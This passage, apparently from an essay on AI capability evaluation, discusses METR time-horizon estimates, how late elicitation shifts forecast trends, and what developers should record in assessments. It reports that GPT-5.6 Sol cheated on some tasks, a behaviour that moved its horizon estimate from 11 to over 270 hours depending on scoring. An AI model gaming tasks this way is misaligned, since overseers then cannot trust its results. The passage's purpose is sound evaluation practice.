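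For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule affected METR's time horizon estimate far more than statistical uncertainty did. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Which rule is right depends on the purpose. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it didn't get the software. But a model that cheated on a task might have succeeded if it had tried to do it properly, so an assessor can't rely on the 11-hour figure as an upper limit. The 270-hour figure, in turn, may count long tasks the model never did. Quoting either number without its rule would badly mislead a later reader.

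### Where measurement stood in November 2026

METR published a larger update on 20 November. Its main conclusion is that research-related abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from tests of publicly available models, so its results don't cover the unreleased models that METR studied inside Anthropic.

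*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

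In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble parts of research that a program can't check, such as choosing what to work on next.

These two failures were also observed under specific conditions. "Models can't design a useful evaluation" means that certain models failed to do so on METR's harness in autumn 2026, as judged by METR's staff. Using repeated attempts here would take a lot of work, because a person would have to read every proposal. The failure is therefore better evidence about practical use than a failed coding task would be.

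Longer tasks are harder to time. METR used to time programmers it paid to do the tasks, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take the weeks off. Testers can estimate the time instead, but if their estimate is twice the true figure, a model that completes the task gets credit for twice as much human work as it should.

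The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied. He also thinks benchmarks select clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade them.

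That is good evidence that a horizon shouldn't be taken to describe office work. It is weaker evidence about the limit of what the models can do, because results from real use also depend on which tasks employees hand over and how well they set them up. OpenAI's staff in October were using the methods they had at the time, just as Meta's testers used a single prompt in April 2024. A threat assessment can use both horizons and results from real use, provided it keeps them separate.

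### What a late discovery does to a trend

People who forecast AI usually plot each model's ability against its release date and draw a line through the points. When someone later gets better results from an old model, that model's point should move up but stay at its original release date, which may change the slope of the line.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases three models a year apart. Their time horizons measured at release are 1, 4 and 16 hours, so the horizon doubles every six months. Later, a better harness doubles the horizon of one or more of them.

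| Which horizons the new harness doubles | First model, month 0 | Second model, month 12 | Third model, month 24 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 6 months |
| First model's only | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 8 months |
| Second model's only | 1 hour | 8 hours | 16 hours | 6 months |
| Third model's only | 1 hour | 4 hours | 32 hours | 4.8 months |
| All three | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 6 months |

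The doubling times come from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. With three evenly spaced points, the slope depends only on the first and the last, so the second model's result doesn't change it. If all three horizons double, the slope stays the same but the line reaches 16 hours in month 18 instead of month 24. The date of a capability threshold can therefore move by half a year without any change in the rate of progress.

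Plotting a late result at the wrong date hides the effect. Suppose someone shows in month 12 that the first model could complete 4-hour tasks. If a forecaster plots this result at month 12, it falls exactly on the original line and the forecast seems to need no correction. Plotting it at the correct date, month 0, increases the estimated doubling time from six months to twelve.

Downward corrections also change the trend. If an analyst cuts only the third model's horizon by 20%, from 16 hours to 12.8, the doubling time grows from 6 months to about 6.5. METR's March correction affected recent models, so it probably flattened the trend slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol could change the trend much more. A horizon of 11 hours would suggest no progress over Opus 4.6's 12 hours, while 270 hours would be four and a half doublings.

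Testers rarely go back to every model. When METR introduced a new set of tasks and new software for running them in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had been far from the best when they were released. These are sensible reasons, but if testers use a better harness only on the newer models, the measured trend will be too steep, as in the fourth row of the table.

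The trend can also be biased in the other direction, because users have had years to find out what an old model can do and only weeks with the newest one. If each model is scored by the best result it has ever achieved, the newest models' scores will be too low and the trend too flat. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between benchmarks.

METR's January revision shows how much the estimated growth rate can change even when most of the new estimates fall within the old error bars. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 21-fold at the first rate and about 48-fold at the second. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly moved from 196 days. The revision changed the tasks as well as the software, so the whole difference can't be attributed to better elicitation.

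### What to write down

Most of the information a later reader needs is easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct afterward. The table adds some invented details to show how Larch's developer might have written its February assessment.

| What to state | Larch's assessment |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | The weights from the end of training in January, before refusal training |
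| When the tests ran | 3 to 14 February |
| Harness and budget | Plain harness, no notes, can't run code, 5 million tokens and one attempt per job |
| Result and scoring rule | 20 of 100 jobs, with no partial credit and cheating counted as failure |
| Whose effort the testers stood in for | A team of three with two weeks and published methods |
| What the testers didn't try | Scaffolds with memory, repeated attempts, fine-tuning |
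| Why the model failed | In 45 of the 80 failed jobs, it lost track of earlier work |
| Who holds the weights | Only the developer |
| When the conclusion lapses | After three months, or when someone shows a scaffold that fixes the memory problem |

The entry on why the model failed is probably the most useful to a later reader. A model that failed 45 jobs because it lost track of its work might complete many of them if it had a way to keep notes. A new scaffold would be much less likely to help if the model had misunderstood the engineering in those jobs. With this entry in the table, a reader in February could have seen that the score of 20 might not last.

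The developer should also keep the full records of the runs. If it later finds a broken checker or changes its mind about what counts as cheating, it can regrade the February answers without running the model again. For abilities that could do serious harm, publishing the harness and transcripts might help an attacker, so the developer may have to share them only with outside reviewers. It can still publish the dates, budget and scoring rule.
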